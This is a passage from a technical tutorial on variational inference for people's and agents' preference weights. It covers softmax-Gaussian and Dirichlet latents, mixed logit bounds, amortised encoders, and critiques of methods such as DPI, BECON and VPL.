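Adding a constant c to every entry of z multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c), and the factors cancel. The latents (0, 0.41, 0.92) and (5, 5.41, 5.92) therefore describe the same person. The likelihood is flat in the direction where all the entries rise together, so observing more of the person's choices gives no information about where z lies along that direction. For the same reason, each set of derivatives above sums to zero.

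Only the prior constrains this direction. When every μ_k rises by the same small amount, the expected log-likelihood doesn't change, and the ELBO changes at a rate of −Σ_k μ_k. This rate must be zero at the best fit, so the entries of μ sum to zero. In the exact posterior, the sum of the entries of z has the same spread as under the prior, however many questions the person answers.

The weights depend only on contrasts between the z's, so an analyst should not read μ_k as the importance of objective k, or σ_k as the uncertainty about its weight. Under q, the contrast z_j − z_k has variance σ_j² + σ_k². The redundant direction also adds to the KL penalty. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5 throughout, 0.32 of the 1.20 nats came from narrowing the distribution of the sum, which has no effect on the weights.

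### What the standard normal prior assumes

With two objectives, N(0, I) is a nearly neutral prior. The contrast z₁ − z₂ has a standard deviation of √2, so 95% of its prior mass lies between −2.77 and 2.77, which puts ω₁ between 0.06 and 0.94. The density of ω₁ is 1.13 times that of a uniform distribution at an even split and 0.94 times at ω₁ = 0.1. It falls off only near the ends, to 0.15 times at ω₁ = 0.01.

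With 100 objectives, the same prior amounts to a strong assumption that people care about many things at once. The largest of 100 standard normals is typically about 2.5, and its exponential is about 12. The exponentials of all 100 add up to roughly 163, so the largest weight is typically near 0.07. Under this prior, the probability that any objective has more than half the weight is about 2 in 100,000, and the probability that any has more than 0.9 is less than one in ten billion.

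Evidence can overcome this, but it takes many answers. The most probable latent that gives one objective half the weight and splits the rest evenly has a prior log-density 10.5 nats below that of equal weights. If a person with equal weights would be indifferent on every question, each answer can favour the lopsided latent by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, so it takes at least 16 answers to make up the difference.

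The analyst can widen the prior, but the right width depends on the number of objectives. With a standard deviation of 3 for each entry, the largest of 100 weights is typically around 0.4. With two objectives, the same standard deviation implies that 60% of people put more than 0.9 of their weight on one objective. A sensible check is to draw weight vectors from the prior before fitting the model and see whether they represent plausible preferences.

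The prior can be useful early in training. Cao and colleagues say that it keeps DPI's weights close to uniform while the network that predicts returns is still inaccurate, which prevents the agent from committing to an extreme trade-off based on bad predictions. They report no systematic early collapse onto one set of preferences. But when a system estimates a person's weights, the same pull toward uniform weights biases the estimate if that person has lopsided priorities.

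### The softmax of the mean is not the mean weight

After fitting, softmax(μ) can differ a lot from the average of softmax(z) as an estimate of the weights, because the softmax is nonlinear. Suppose there are two objectives and the contrast z₁ − z₂ has mean 2 and standard deviation 2 under q. Then softmax(μ) gives ω₁ = 0.88, but the mean of ω₁ is 0.78. The mean is lower because a contrast 2 above its expected value raises the weight only to 0.98, whereas one 2 below cuts it to 0.50.

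Utility is linear in the weights, so using the mean weight ranks options by expected utility. Suppose the person could give up one point of objective 1 to gain five points of objective 2. At ω₁ = 0.88, the trade loses 0.88 and gains 0.60, so a system using softmax(μ) would reject it. At the mean weight under the same q, the trade loses 0.78 and gains 1.12, so a system using the mean would accept it. With two objectives, 0.88 is still the median of ω₁, and the 95% interval for the contrast, −1.92 to 5.92, converts directly to 0.13 to 0.997 for the weight. With three or more objectives, each weight depends on several contrasts, so the intervals have to be computed by sampling from q.

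### Other distributions on the simplex

The main alternative is the Dirichlet distribution, which is defined on the simplex and so needs no softmax. It has one positive parameter α_k per objective. If A is their sum, the mean of ω_k is m_k = α_k/A and its variance is m_k(1 − m_k)/(A + 1). The means can be computed without sampling, and there is no redundant direction. The Dirichlet can also easily represent people who care mostly about one objective. With 100 objectives, the largest weight averages about 0.62 when every α_k is 0.01, but only 0.05 when every α_k is 1. The latter distribution is uniform over the simplex, so a uniform prior favours lopsided preferences even less than N(0, I) does.

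Once the means are set, A is the only parameter left, and it controls the precision of every weight at once. Suppose a person has answered many questions about safety against everything else but none about cost against speed. The safety weight is known to be 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, but the other half could be split between cost and speed in any way. A Dirichlet that matches the safety weight needs A + 1 = 625. This gives a cost weight of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.017, although the correct standard deviation is about 0.14 if all splits are equally likely.

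Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, use Dirichlet weights in Variational Reward Modeling, a method for training the reward models that score chatbot responses. One network maps the prompt to α, and another maps the prompt and response to Gaussian features. A third part combines the weights and features into a reward, which enters a Bradley–Terry likelihood. The ELBO has the same structure as before, with a KL term for the weights and another for each response's features. The term for the weights is

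KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(α⁰)) = log Γ(A) − Σ_k log Γ(α_k) − log Γ(A⁰) + Σ_k log Γ(α⁰_k) + Σ_k (α_k − α⁰_k)[ψ(α_k) − ψ(A)]

where α⁰ holds the parameters of the prior, A⁰ is their sum, Γ is the gamma function and ψ is the derivative of its logarithm. A Dirichlet draw can't be written as a mean plus scaled noise, so VRM uses implicit reparameterisation, which gets the derivatives from the cumulative distribution function. It takes one draw per update.

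VRM's weights, α, depend on the prompt rather than the person, so two users who type the same request get the same α, however many choices either has made. During training, Liu and colleagues also push the weights towards the preferred response's scores for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. This treats a high honesty score as a sign that honesty mattered, even if the rejected response was just as honest. VRM predicted preferences better than an ordinary reward model, for example with 85.4% accuracy against 76.7% on the safety part of a standard benchmark. But removing the push towards the scores caused no noticeable drop in reward-model accuracy, so accuracy cannot show whether the weights measure how much each quality mattered.

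Log-ratio transforms keep the Gaussian but remove the redundant direction. The simplest version fixes the last entry of z at zero, so the others become log(ω_k/ω_d). The choice of reference objective then affects the prior. With three objectives and standard normal log-ratios, the reference has a mean weight of 0.31 and the other two about 0.345 each. The log-ratio between those two also has twice the variance of either one's log-ratio with the reference. Rotated contrasts avoid this asymmetry. For three objectives they are (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂ − 2z₃)/√6, which are independent standard normals under the original prior and lose no information about the weights. Only d − 1 numbers remain, so a full covariance matrix is practical for small d.

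Stick-breaking divides the weight in stages. The first objective gets a share v₁ of the whole, the second gets a share v₂ of what remains, and so on, with each share equal to the logistic function of a Gaussian. This suits the person who has answered only questions about safety, because if safety comes first, v₁ can be precise while the split between cost and speed stays uncertain. The softmax of independent Gaussians cannot represent this, because cost and speed would have to move in opposite directions to leave safety unchanged. The drawback of stick-breaking is that the order matters. If all the Gaussians have mean zero, the first of 100 objectives has an average weight of 0.5 and the tenth has 0.001, so the analyst has to shift the means to give the objectives equal average weights.

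| Construction | Numbers to fit for d objectives | Main limitation | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of independent Gaussians | 2d | Redundant direction; no correlations in z | Many objectives with no natural order |
| Dirichlet | d | One overall precision | Priors that allow single-minded people; quick means |
| Log-ratios with full covariance | (d − 1)(d + 2)/2 | Cost grows with d² | Few objectives, unevenly covered by the questions |
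| Stick-breaking | 2(d − 1) | Depends on the order | One objective set against the rest, or a natural hierarchy |

### Origins in topic models and consumer choice

The softmax of a Gaussian has a logistic-normal distribution, which statisticians first studied for data such as the proportions of minerals in rock samples. *A Correlated Topic Model of Science* (Blei and Lafferty, 2007) used it with variational inference to model documents. A document's topic proportions play the same role as preference weights, and each word is evidence about them. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix can represent correlations between topics, such as an article about genetics being more likely to be about disease than about X-ray astronomy. Earlier topic models gave the proportions a Dirichlet prior, under which they are nearly independent.

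Blei and Lafferty compared the correlated model with the Dirichlet model on 1,452 articles that the journal *Science* published in 1960. The Dirichlet model fit unseen articles best with about 30 topics, and the correlated model with about 90. Given only a few words of an article, the correlated model predicted the rest with about 10% lower perplexity, a measure of uncertainty.

Preference models that use N(0, I) lose this advantage, because it came from estimating the prior's covariance from many documents. Under N(0, I) all objectives are interchangeable, and since the weights sum to one, any two weights must have correlation −1/(d − 1), the same as under a Dirichlet with equal parameters. To represent a tendency for people who care about cost to care about speed too, for example, the analyst has to estimate the prior's mean and covariance from a population.

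Mixed logit models do estimate them. In these models, which include Revelt and Train's model of customers' tastes, each person has unconstrained Gaussian coefficients b and chooses option j with probability exp⟨b, x_j⟩ / Σ_l exp⟨b, x_l⟩. *Variational inference for large-scale models of discrete choice* (Braun and McAuliffe, 2008) fits such models by maximising an ELBO. The log of a choice probability is ⟨b, x_j⟩ minus log Σ_l exp⟨b, x_l⟩. The average of the first term is easy to compute, but the average of the second, known as the log-sum-exp term, has no closed form. The topic model has the same difficulty, and *Variational Inference in Nonconjugate Models* (2012) treats the topic model and logistic regression as cases of one general problem.

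Blei and Lafferty solve it with a further bound. The logarithm lies below each of its tangents, so for any positive ζ, log S ≤ S/ζ − 1 + log ζ, where S is the sum of exponentials. The average of S is easy, because the exponential of a Gaussian with mean m and variance v has mean exp(m + v/2). The best ζ is the average of S itself, which turns the bound into

E[log Σ_l exp(u_l)] ≤ log Σ_l exp(m_l + v_l/2)

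where u_l is the lth exponent, with mean m_l and variance v_l. Braun and McAuliffe derive the same formula from Jensen's inequality and compare it with the delta method, which replaces the log-sum-exp by a second-order Taylor approximation around the mean. For two independent standard normal exponents, the exact average is 0.90, the bound gives 1.19 and the delta method 0.94.

A loose bound can make the fitted uncertainty too small. Suppose a person chooses twenty times between two options that differ by 1 on a single attribute and picks each one ten times, and the coefficient has a standard normal prior. The best Gaussian fit has a standard deviation of about 0.42. With the bound, the fitted standard deviation depends on how the analyst records the attribute. It is 0.41 if the two values are −0.5 and 0.5, 0.30 if they are 0 and 1, and 0.02 if they are 10 and 11. The choice probabilities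 are the same in all three cases, but the bound's variance terms grow with the square of the recorded values. An analyst who uses this bound should centre the attributes first.

The delta method depends only on differences between options, so it gives 0.41 every time. Braun and McAuliffe found it more accurate in their simulations, but it is no longer a bound. If one exponent is fixed at 0 and the other has mean −4 and standard deviation 2, the exact average is 0.086 and the delta method gives 0.053, so the objective is higher than the true ELBO. Tan (2014), in *Stochastic variational inference for large-scale discrete choice models using adaptive batch sizes*, warns that convergence is therefore not guaranteed. In a few experiments, the supposed lower bound swung widely and went to minus infinity. Tan's remedies include changing the starting values and estimating the averages by simulation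 instead.

With softmax weights inside a Bradley–Terry likelihood, the utilities are no longer linear in the Gaussian variable, so neither formula applies directly. The algorithm above therefore uses random draws, which estimate the ELBO without bias. Simulation is also practical for mixed logit. In *Variational Bayesian Inference for Mixed Logit Models*, Krueger, Bansal and colleagues (2020) estimate the log-sum-exp term with quasi-Monte Carlo draws, which cover the space more evenly than random ones. Their method was 2.8 to 17.7 times faster than the two alternatives they tested, with comparable or better accuracy.

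Krueger and colleagues also found that how a model is written can change the fit. In their model, tastes vary between people and between one person's choices. When they drew each choice's taste from a Gaussian centred on the person's own taste, they severely underestimated the variation between people because of q's independence assumption. They instead wrote each choice's taste as the person's own taste plus a separate deviation, which leaves the model unchanged.

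Variational methods predicted choices accurately in early tests. Braun and McAuliffe simulated 32 populations of 250 to 25,000 people who made 25 choices each, and compared the predicted choice probabilities for a typical new person with the true ones. The error was below 3 percentage points in every case, with no practical difference between the variational methods and Markov chain Monte Carlo where the latter could finish. For the largest and most varied population, the variational methods took about an hour, while Markov chain Monte Carlo would have taken two days. This test averages over a whole population, so it is good evidence for forecasting demand but gives little evidence about whether the interval for one person's taste has the right width.

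### Amortised encoders

The eight-step algorithm runs a new optimisation for every person, and again after every new answer. An amortised encoder avoids this by using a neural network that takes the evidence as input and returns μ and log σ. Training adjusts the network's parameters to raise the ELBO summed over many people or moments, using the same reparameterised draws. After training, each new estimate takes one pass through the network.

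In DPI's maze experiments, the input is the agent's last three image observations. Convolutional layers summarise each image, and a recurrent network (one that reads a sequence in order and carries a memory forward) combines the summaries. Two small networks produce the mean and the standard deviation of the five entries of z. With this encoder, the agent reached the goal in 59% of episodes, against about 1% for the best agent with fixed weights. An agent trained on success alone, with no preference weights, reached it in 61%, although its average return was much lower. These results show that the encoder helps the agent act well, but not whether its uncertainty is right, because the maze has no true preference weights to compare with.

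An encoder is usually less accurate than a separate fit for each person, because it uses the same network parameters for everyone. An analyst can measure the lost accuracy by starting the eight-step algorithm at the encoder's output for a sample of people and seeing how far the ELBO rises. People whose answers differ from those in the training data are worth including in the sample, because the encoder wasn't trained to be accurate for them.

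The encoder's design also affects the stated uncertainty. If a person's weights are fixed and the answers are independent, the exact posterior does not depend on the order of the answers, but a recurrent network can give different results for different orders. Converting each answer into a vector and adding the vectors removes that problem. Averaging them also removes it, but unless the network also receives the number of answers, it produces the same μ and σ for five answers as for fifty in the same proportions, so the stated uncertainty cannot shrink as evidence accumulates.

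## What the trained objective rewards

The meaning of the inferred weights depends on the training objective, because training moves the encoder towards whatever outputs score best. Dynamic Preference Inference, for example, combines the softmax of a Gaussian with a bound based on returns, two extra losses and a rule for picking the best of several sampled weight vectors.

### An agent that sets its own priorities

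The weights in DPI are the agent's own working priorities, not a user's. Cao and colleagues start from the idea that people revise their goals as circumstances change. In their example, someone in a queue waits patiently at first, then cuts in as time and energy run out. They assume hidden true weights that drift over time, but state that these weights don't affect how the environment behaves in their experiments. The true weights therefore have no effect on anything the agent observes, and there is no outside fact against which to check the posterior.

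At each step in the maze, the agent does the following:

1. The encoder reads the last three observations and outputs μ and σ.
2. The agent draws eight latents from q and turns each one into a weight vector ω.
3. For each ω, a critic network predicts V(s, ω), the return on every objective if the agent acts on ω from state s.
4. The agent keeps the weight vector with the highest ⟨ω, V(s, ω)⟩, written ω̂, and its policy picks an action suited to ω̂.

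Training improves the policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using ω̂ to combine the rewards into one number. It trains the encoder to minimise

−β E_q⟨ω, G⟩ + λ KL(q ‖ N(0, I)) + 0.1 L_dir + 0.01 L_stab

where G lists the estimated return on each objective from that step onwards. With the KL weight λ at 1, the first two terms are the negative of the return-based ELBO. The paper gives two values for λ. The derivation and the algorithm listing use 1, while the table of hyperparameters lists 0.1.

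The direction loss L_dir is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the encoder's predicted weights and G. If G = (6, 4), the loss is zero at weights of (0.6, 0.4), so it favours weights in proportion to the returns. Cao and colleagues add it because maximising utility alone could make the weights oscillate or follow temporary fluctuations. They say it discourages the agent from giving weight to objectives it cannot currently attain. The self-consistency loss L_stab is the squared distance between the predicted weights and ω̂, so it trains the encoder to predict the weights the agent selected.

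### How well the agent performs

The main tests use two small simulated worlds with five rewards each. In Queue, the agent can wait or cut in line. It earns reward for moving forward and for getting served before a deadline, and receives penalties for time, energy and unfairness. A burst of arrivals, slower service or a sudden loss of energy can change the situation partway through. In Maze, the agent has 200 steps to get from one corner to the opposite corner. A penalty for stepping on hazards replaces the one for unfairness. Events in Maze cut the remaining time by 30%, add hazards or double the energy each step uses.

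Cao and colleagues trained each agent ten times and evaluated every run on 200 episodes. Their strongest comparison is an oracle that receives the event signals plus time and energy information, and uses hand-written rules to adjust its weights at every step.

| Agent | Queue return | Queue success | Maze return | Maze success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −24.2 | 17.3% | −223.6 | 0.0% |
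| Fixed weights | −4.2 | 10.1% | 16.2 | 1.1% |
| Weights redrawn at random | −4.3 | 11.4% | −23.7 | 0.0% |
| Hand-written weights for each event | −1.6 | 10.1% | −3.7 | 0.0% |
| Envelope Q-learning, weights set by rule | −3.5 | 25.1% | 10.4 | 0.0% |
| Trained on return alone | 15.0 | 1.0% | 85.6 | 0.1% |
| Trained on success alone | −5.6 | 46.9% | −15.3 | 61.1% |
| DPI | 10.3 | 40.0% | 30.2 | 59.0% |
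| Privileged oracle | 14.4 | 49.3% | 40.3 | 62.9% |

In Maze, DPI gets within four percentage points of the oracle's success rate without seeing the event signals. In both worlds, the agent trained on success alone had a higher success rate than DPI, although Cao and colleagues claim that DPI beats the agents trained on a single measure. It is fairer to say that DPI does reasonably well on both measures, while each specialised agent does badly on one. In a third test, a simulated cheetah runs under changing time and energy limits. DPI succeeded 81.0% of the time, the envelope method 53.3% and the oracle almost always.

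None of the reported measures tests calibration. Return and success measure how well the agent acts, and post-shift performance measures its average return in the first one to eight steps after an event. Return scores the agent with a fixed set of evaluation weights. The remaining measure, alignment, is the cosine similarity between ω̂ and the current reward vector. DPI's alignment stays positive and rises sharply after events, while the baselines' alignment is near zero or negative.

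High alignment is unsurprising, because the direction loss trains the encoder on nearly the same quantity. The alignment measure also favours objectives that give positive rewards over those that only give penalties. Suppose one step in Maze yields 1 for progress, −1 for time, −0.1 for energy and 0 for the rest. Putting all the weight on progress gives an alignment of 0.71, while equal weights give −0.03, so an agent with sensible, balanced priorities would look misaligned.

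In the ablations, removing any one of the KL term, the direction loss or the self-consistency loss lowered post-shift performance. Replacing PPO with Q-learning, which learns action values instead of a separate policy, cut Maze success from 59.0% to 42.9%. An encoder that saw only the current observation did much worse than one that saw a longer history, although the gains levelled off at about nine observations. Halving the weight on the direction loss cut Queue success from 40.0% to 30.4%, with stated margins of only about three points on each figure, although Cao and colleagues describe DPI as fairly robust to the weights on the two extra losses.

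These ablations show that the parts of the objective help the agent act well. They don't include a version with σ held constant, or one that draws a single weight vector instead of eight, so it is unclear whether the agent benefits from a learned estimate of its own uncertainty or whether any moderate random variation in the weights would work as well.

### Evidence favours the highest return

The utility ⟨ω, G⟩ is linear in ω, so its maximum over the simplex is at a corner, where all the weight is on the objective with the highest return. Only the prior holds the weights back from that corner. (The score also lacks the normaliser that a likelihood needs.) With two objectives, the distribution that q approximates can be written in terms of the contrast c = z₁ − z₂:

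p*(c) ∝ exp(−c²/4 + sω₁), where ω₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−c)) and s = β(G₁ − G₂)/λ

The term −c²/4 comes from the prior, under which c has variance 2. The strength s combines everything else, including the rationality coefficient, the gap between the returns and the KL weight. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at c = 2sω₁(1 − ω₁). A Gaussian with the same curvature at the peak has variance 1 / [½ + sω₁(1 − ω₁)(2ω₁ − 1)], which gives an approximate 95% interval for c. Converting the peak and the interval to weights gives:

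| Strength s | ω₁ at the peak | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 to 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.10 to 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.58 to 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.93 to 0.99 |

When the returns are equal, s is zero and the posterior equals the prior, however large the returns are and however often the agent observes them. The bound therefore cannot produce a confident belief that two objectives matter equally. Similarly, for any number of objectives, the posterior density at equal weights is never higher than the prior density there. The prior is symmetric, so its mean is equal weights. Jensen's inequality then implies that the prior average of exp(β⟨ω, G⟩/λ), which normalises the posterior, is at least as large as the value of that expression at equal weights.

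Choices between options don't have this limitation. If a person accepts 50 of 100 offers to trade one point of one objective for one point of the other, the 95% interval for each weight is about 0.40 to 0.60 under Bradley–Terry with β = 2 and a weak prior. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) learns from pairwise comparisons of this kind. It uses a probit likelihood and a mean-field approximation, so variational inference itself doesn't rule out a confident estimate of balanced weights.

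Cao and colleagues say that ambiguous situations produce broader posteriors. Under the bound, this happens only if the ambiguity brings the average returns closer together. Because utility is linear, the objective averaged over many visits to the same situation depends on G only through its average. If the return on objective 1 is 10 higher than the return on objective 2 every time, s is 10 (with β = λ = 1). If the gap is −30 half the time and +50 the other half, s is still 10, and the interval is just as narrow.

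The number of observations doesn't have its usual effect on the width either, because the KL term compares q with N(0, I) at every step, not with the belief from the step before. A hundred steps of consistent experience therefore don't accumulate as evidence the way a hundred answers from a person would. The target narrows when the return gap grows, and a single large return can narrow it as much as a long run of small ones.

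Strangely, the bound can put less weight on energy when the energy penalty grows. In the cheetah environment, an energy drought doubles the energy penalty for movement, and a speed surge multiplies the speed reward by 1.5. If speed and energy are the only objectives, with returns of 10 and −2, then s = 12 and the weight on speed peaks at 0.90. If the agent keeps moving in the same way, a speed surge raises s to 17 and the weight on speed to 0.92. But an energy drought also raises s, to 14, and the weight on speed to 0.91, so the weight on energy falls.

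The same thing happens to fairness in Queue. Cutting in line lowers the fairness return, so training on the bound reduces the weight on fairness in situations where the agent tends to cut. This fits the paper's story of a person who rationalises queue-jumping. But this kind of inference would often be backwards for a real user, since someone who keeps having accidents may well care more about safety than before.

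In sample episodes from Maze, the agent avoids hazards more after new ones appear. However, the policy observes the hazards directly, so this behaviour alone doesn't show that the weight on hazards increased.

### Reward units and the KL weight

Under the formula for s, changing the reward units changes the estimated weight and its interval. Suppose the return gap is 1 when the rewards are in euros, with β = λ = 1. The weight on objective 1 peaks at 0.62, and the interval covers most of the possible range. If the analyst records the same rewards in cents, the gap becomes 100, the peak moves to 0.98 and the interval narrows to between 0.93 and 0.99, even though the agent has learned nothing new.

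Cao and colleagues set β to 1 "without loss of generality". This is correct in that changing β has the same effect on the utility term as rescaling every reward. But with β fixed, the choice of reward scale also determines how confident the agent is.

Moving the zero point of one objective can even reverse the estimate. Suppose every episode lasts 20 steps, and in one of them the agent earns 12 points for progress and steps on hazards four times. If it loses a point each time it steps on a hazard, the returns are 12 and −4, and the weight on progress peaks at 0.92. If the designer instead awards a point for each safe step, the returns are 12 and 16, and the weight on progress peaks at 0.21. Yet for any fixed weights, the two designs rank all behaviour identically, because the second adds the same 20 points to the hazard return in every episode.

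Reward scale can be informative if the designer chose it to represent importance, as with the cheetah's speed surge. Most environments mix such choices with arbitrary ones, like step size or episode length. The maze's time penalty is 1 per step, so with the paper's discount factor of 0.99, a 20-step walk straight to the goal returns about 18 for progress and −18 for time. If the returns enter the bound unscaled, these two objectives alone give s = 36 at a KL weight of 1.

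Lowering the KL weight λ has the same effect on the target as multiplying every return. Dividing E_q[log p(D | z)] − λ KL(q ‖ p(z)) by λ does not move its maximum, and it gives an ordinary ELBO with the likelihood raised to the power 1/λ. At λ = 0.1, each observation therefore counts ten times. The two published values of λ for DPI are 1 and 0.1. With a return gap of 10, λ = 1 gives a 95% interval of 0.58 to 0.98, and λ = 0.1 gives 0.93 to 0.99.

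With a correct likelihood and plenty of data, a low KL weight mainly makes the interval too narrow. In the earlier example of a person who accepted 64 of 100 swaps, with β = 2, the estimate was 0.64 and the interval was 0.54 to 0.75. With a KL weight of λ = 0.1, the estimate is almost the same, but the interval shrinks to 0.61 to 0.68. The estimated standard deviation is too small by a factor of √10, so a nominal 95% interval has about 46% coverage. Some reward models use KL weights far below 0.1. A KL weight above 1 makes the intervals too wide.

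Cao and colleagues observed that DPI's weights become more concentrated during training as the critic improves, which they interpret as a smooth move from exploration to specialised priorities. The sensitivity to return size suggests another explanation. A better policy also earns larger returns, which tends to increase the gaps between objectives. The weights would then become more concentrated even if the agent were no better informed about which priorities suit the situation.

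### Choosing the best of eight

Cao and colleagues call their selection step "exactly the envelope operator" from an earlier method, but the two steps differ in an important way. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, train one network to act well under any given weights. Their operator keeps the given weights ω fixed and searches over other weight vectors ω′ for behaviour that ω would rate highly:

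max over a and ω′ of ⟨ω, Q(s, a, ω′)⟩

where Q is the predicted return on each objective. DPI instead scores each sampled ω by its own standard, ⟨ω, V(s, ω)⟩.

Suppose that acting on weights of (0.8, 0.2) yields returns of (10, 1), and acting on (0.3, 0.7) yields (2, 6). The original operator finds the behaviour that best satisfies given preferences. For someone whose weights are (0.3, 0.7), it scores the two behaviours at 3.7 and 4.8 and picks the second. DPI's version instead finds the preferences that are easiest to satisfy. It scores each behaviour with the weights that produced it, which gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 for the first and 4.8 for the second, so it adopts the weights (0.8, 0.2).

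Yang and colleagues also infer hidden preferences from scalar rewards on a new task. Those rewards depend on the hidden weights, so acting on the wrong weights earns less reward, and the search has a correct answer to find. DPI receives only the separate rewards for each objective, so it has no such signal.

DPI's rule also tends to favour lopsided weights. If the policy is optimal for every ω, its scalarised value is the maximum of linear functions of ω and is therefore convex. Suppose the agent can achieve (10, 0), (0, 10) or a compromise of (6, 6). The best value is 6 with equal weights and 9 with weights of (0.9, 0.1). The agent would therefore select the lopsided weights even though a good compromise is available.

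The agent also selects the draw with the highest value however small the differences in value are. Suppose the returns are 5.01 and 5.00 whichever weights the agent acts on. The bound barely moves q from the prior, but value rises very slightly with the contrast, so the agent always selects the draw with the highest contrast of its eight. The highest of eight Gaussian draws is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, which under the prior is a contrast of 2.0, or a weight of 0.88 on objective 1.

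The self-consistency loss then trains the encoder towards the selected weights. If the mean of q moves up, the best of the next eight draws is again about 1.4 standard deviations above it. The target therefore rises with the mean, and the KL term has to limit the drift. At the published weight of 0.01, this pull is weak. With the spread of q held at its prior value, the pull and the KL penalty balance at a weight of about 0.50 if λ is 1, and 0.52 if λ is 0.1. If training applies the loss to random draws instead of the centre of q, the loss also rewards a smaller spread, because scattered draws are further from any target.

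The agent's behaviour creates a stronger feedback. Suppose that pursuing objective 1 yields returns of (10, 0) and pursuing objective 2 yields (0, 10). If the first selected weights favour objective 1, the agent pursues it and collects (10, 0). With β = λ = 1, the bound then supports a weight of 0.88 on objective 1, with an interval of 0.58 to 0.98. If the first selected weights had favoured objective 2, the weight on objective 1 would be 0.12, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.42. Both intervals exclude equal weights, even though the two objectives are symmetric in the environment. The agent's own choice produced the evidence, so more experience of the same kind would only reinforce that choice.

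### A controller or a belief

These problems matter much less if DPI is used only to control an agent and nobody reads q as a belief about a person. The encoder is then a controller that sets priorities to suit the situation, the KL term keeps it from becoming too extreme, and the random draws help it explore. An engineer can tune λ and the reward scale by checking which values lead to good behaviour. Acting on attainable objectives is often sensible, and the results in Maze and the cheetah environment support this use.

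*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such a controller without treating its weights as a posterior. At every step, a learned network gives each agent new weights based on the agent's recurrent summary of its local situation. The method trains this network with meta-gradients, which measure how changing the weights affects what the agent later learns. It needs no prior or likelihood, and it evaluates the weights only by whether they improve cooperation.

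The distinction is harder to maintain when a system uses its reported uncertainty to make decisions. *BECON* (Bui and Huynh, 2026) considers an agent that receives a stated preference, which may be noisy, delayed or incomplete, while the real preference drifts. Its encoder also fits a Gaussian latent to recent history with a KL penalty. But it learns by predicting rewards and costs and reconstructing the stated preference and cost budget, so part of its training signal depends on the real preference.

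BECON then combines the stated and inferred weights. For each objective, the inferred weight gets a share α = α_max exp(−u), where u is the estimated uncertainty and α_max is at most 1. Suppose α_max is 1, the stated weight on safety is 0.3 and the inferred weight is 0.6. With two objectives and the same u for both, u = 2 gives a combined weight of 0.34, close to the stated one. With u = 0.2, the combined weight is 0.55, and the agent largely overrides the stated preference. If the inference is wrong and u is too low, the agent acts on the error. The loss that trains the latent uses squared errors that don't involve u, so it doesn't directly make u match the size of those errors.

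A second defence of DPI's objective treats the score as a loss instead of a likelihood, as in the defence of Wu and colleagues' method. The result is a generalised posterior, also called a Gibbs posterior, in which a loss ℓ takes the place of the negative log-likelihood:

p_η(ω | D) ∝ p(ω) exp(−η ℓ(ω, D))

The scale η sets the weight of the loss relative to the prior. This distribution minimises η E_q[ℓ] + KL(q ‖ p) over all distributions q, so it balances low expected loss against closeness to the prior. DPI's target has this form, with ℓ = −⟨ω, G⟩ and η = β/λ.

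Bayes' rule doesn't determine η, however. Probabilities must sum to one, which fixes the scale of a likelihood, but a loss can be multiplied by any constant. Choosing η by checking coverage requires cases where the true weights, or some substitute for them, are known. If a person's returns are unrelated to what they care about, η should be zero, so that the posterior stays at the prior. A positive η can be justified if people tend to get more of what they value, because the returns then carry some information.

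A well-chosen scale cannot make up for an unsuitable loss. For a user whose true weight on objective 1 is 0.6, a useful posterior would be narrow and centred near 0.6. With DPI's linear loss and two objectives, the peak reaches 0.6 when s is about 0.84, but the approximate 95% interval is then 0.09 to 0.96, almost as wide as the prior's. Increasing η narrows the interval but moves the peak towards 1. To get a narrow interval around the right weight, the analyst needs a loss whose minimum can lie inside the simplex, such as the negative log-likelihood of the user's choices.

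## When the latent stops describing the person

Training on a user's own choices avoids the main flaw in DPI's objective, because those choices depend on what the user wants. But the latent can still end up carrying no information about the user, a failure called posterior collapse. In a collapsed model, q equals the prior for every user, however many questions they have answered.

### A latent for each user

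Poddar, Wan and colleagues, in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, introduced Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which trains one reward model for many users who disagree. VPL scores a chatbot response for a particular user as follows:

1. A language model turns each response that the user has compared, along with its prompt, into an embedding (a long vector that summarises the text).
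2. An amortised encoder reads the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, usually from two to eight comparisons, and outputs μ and σ.
3. VPL draws z from N(μ, diag(σ²)).
4. A second network, the decoder, reads z and the embedding of the new response, and outputs a reward.

The difference between two rewards goes into the Bradley–Terry likelihood. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the ELBO with a KL weight of λ.

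This latent is a general embedding, not a weight vector. In the language experiments it has 512 or 1,024 entries, none of which stands for a named objective. If the encoder and decoder both swapped the roles of two entries, the predictions and the KL penalty would stay the same. An analyst therefore can't use the latent to get an interval for how much someone cares about safety.

Models of preference weights also use an encoder, a Gaussian q and a KL penalty, and they can collapse too. The risk depends on whether the objective scores are fixed or learned. If the scores are fixed, as in the parcel example, the reward ⟨ω, x⟩ always depends on the weights. If a network learns the scores too, it can give a response the same score r on every objective. Because the weights sum to one, the reward is then r for every user, whatever their weights.

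VPL's latent was informative in the original experiments. Poddar and colleagues simulated users who always chose the response that scored higher on one quality. With two types of user, one choosing by helpfulness and the other by honesty, VPL built on the language model GPT-2 predicted 74.8% of choices, while an ordinary reward model predicted 49.8%. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. These tests favoured personalisation because the researchers had removed the pairs on which all the types agreed.

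### How a model learns to ignore the latent

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL often collapses on harder data. They blame noisy feedback that is difficult to compress, and a decoder that can predict well from the text alone. The process can go like this:

1. Early in training, the encoder's output says little about the user, so z is mostly noise.
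2. The decoder learns to predict the choices that most users share, which it can do from the prompt and response. It gives z little influence, because random changes in z make its predictions worse.
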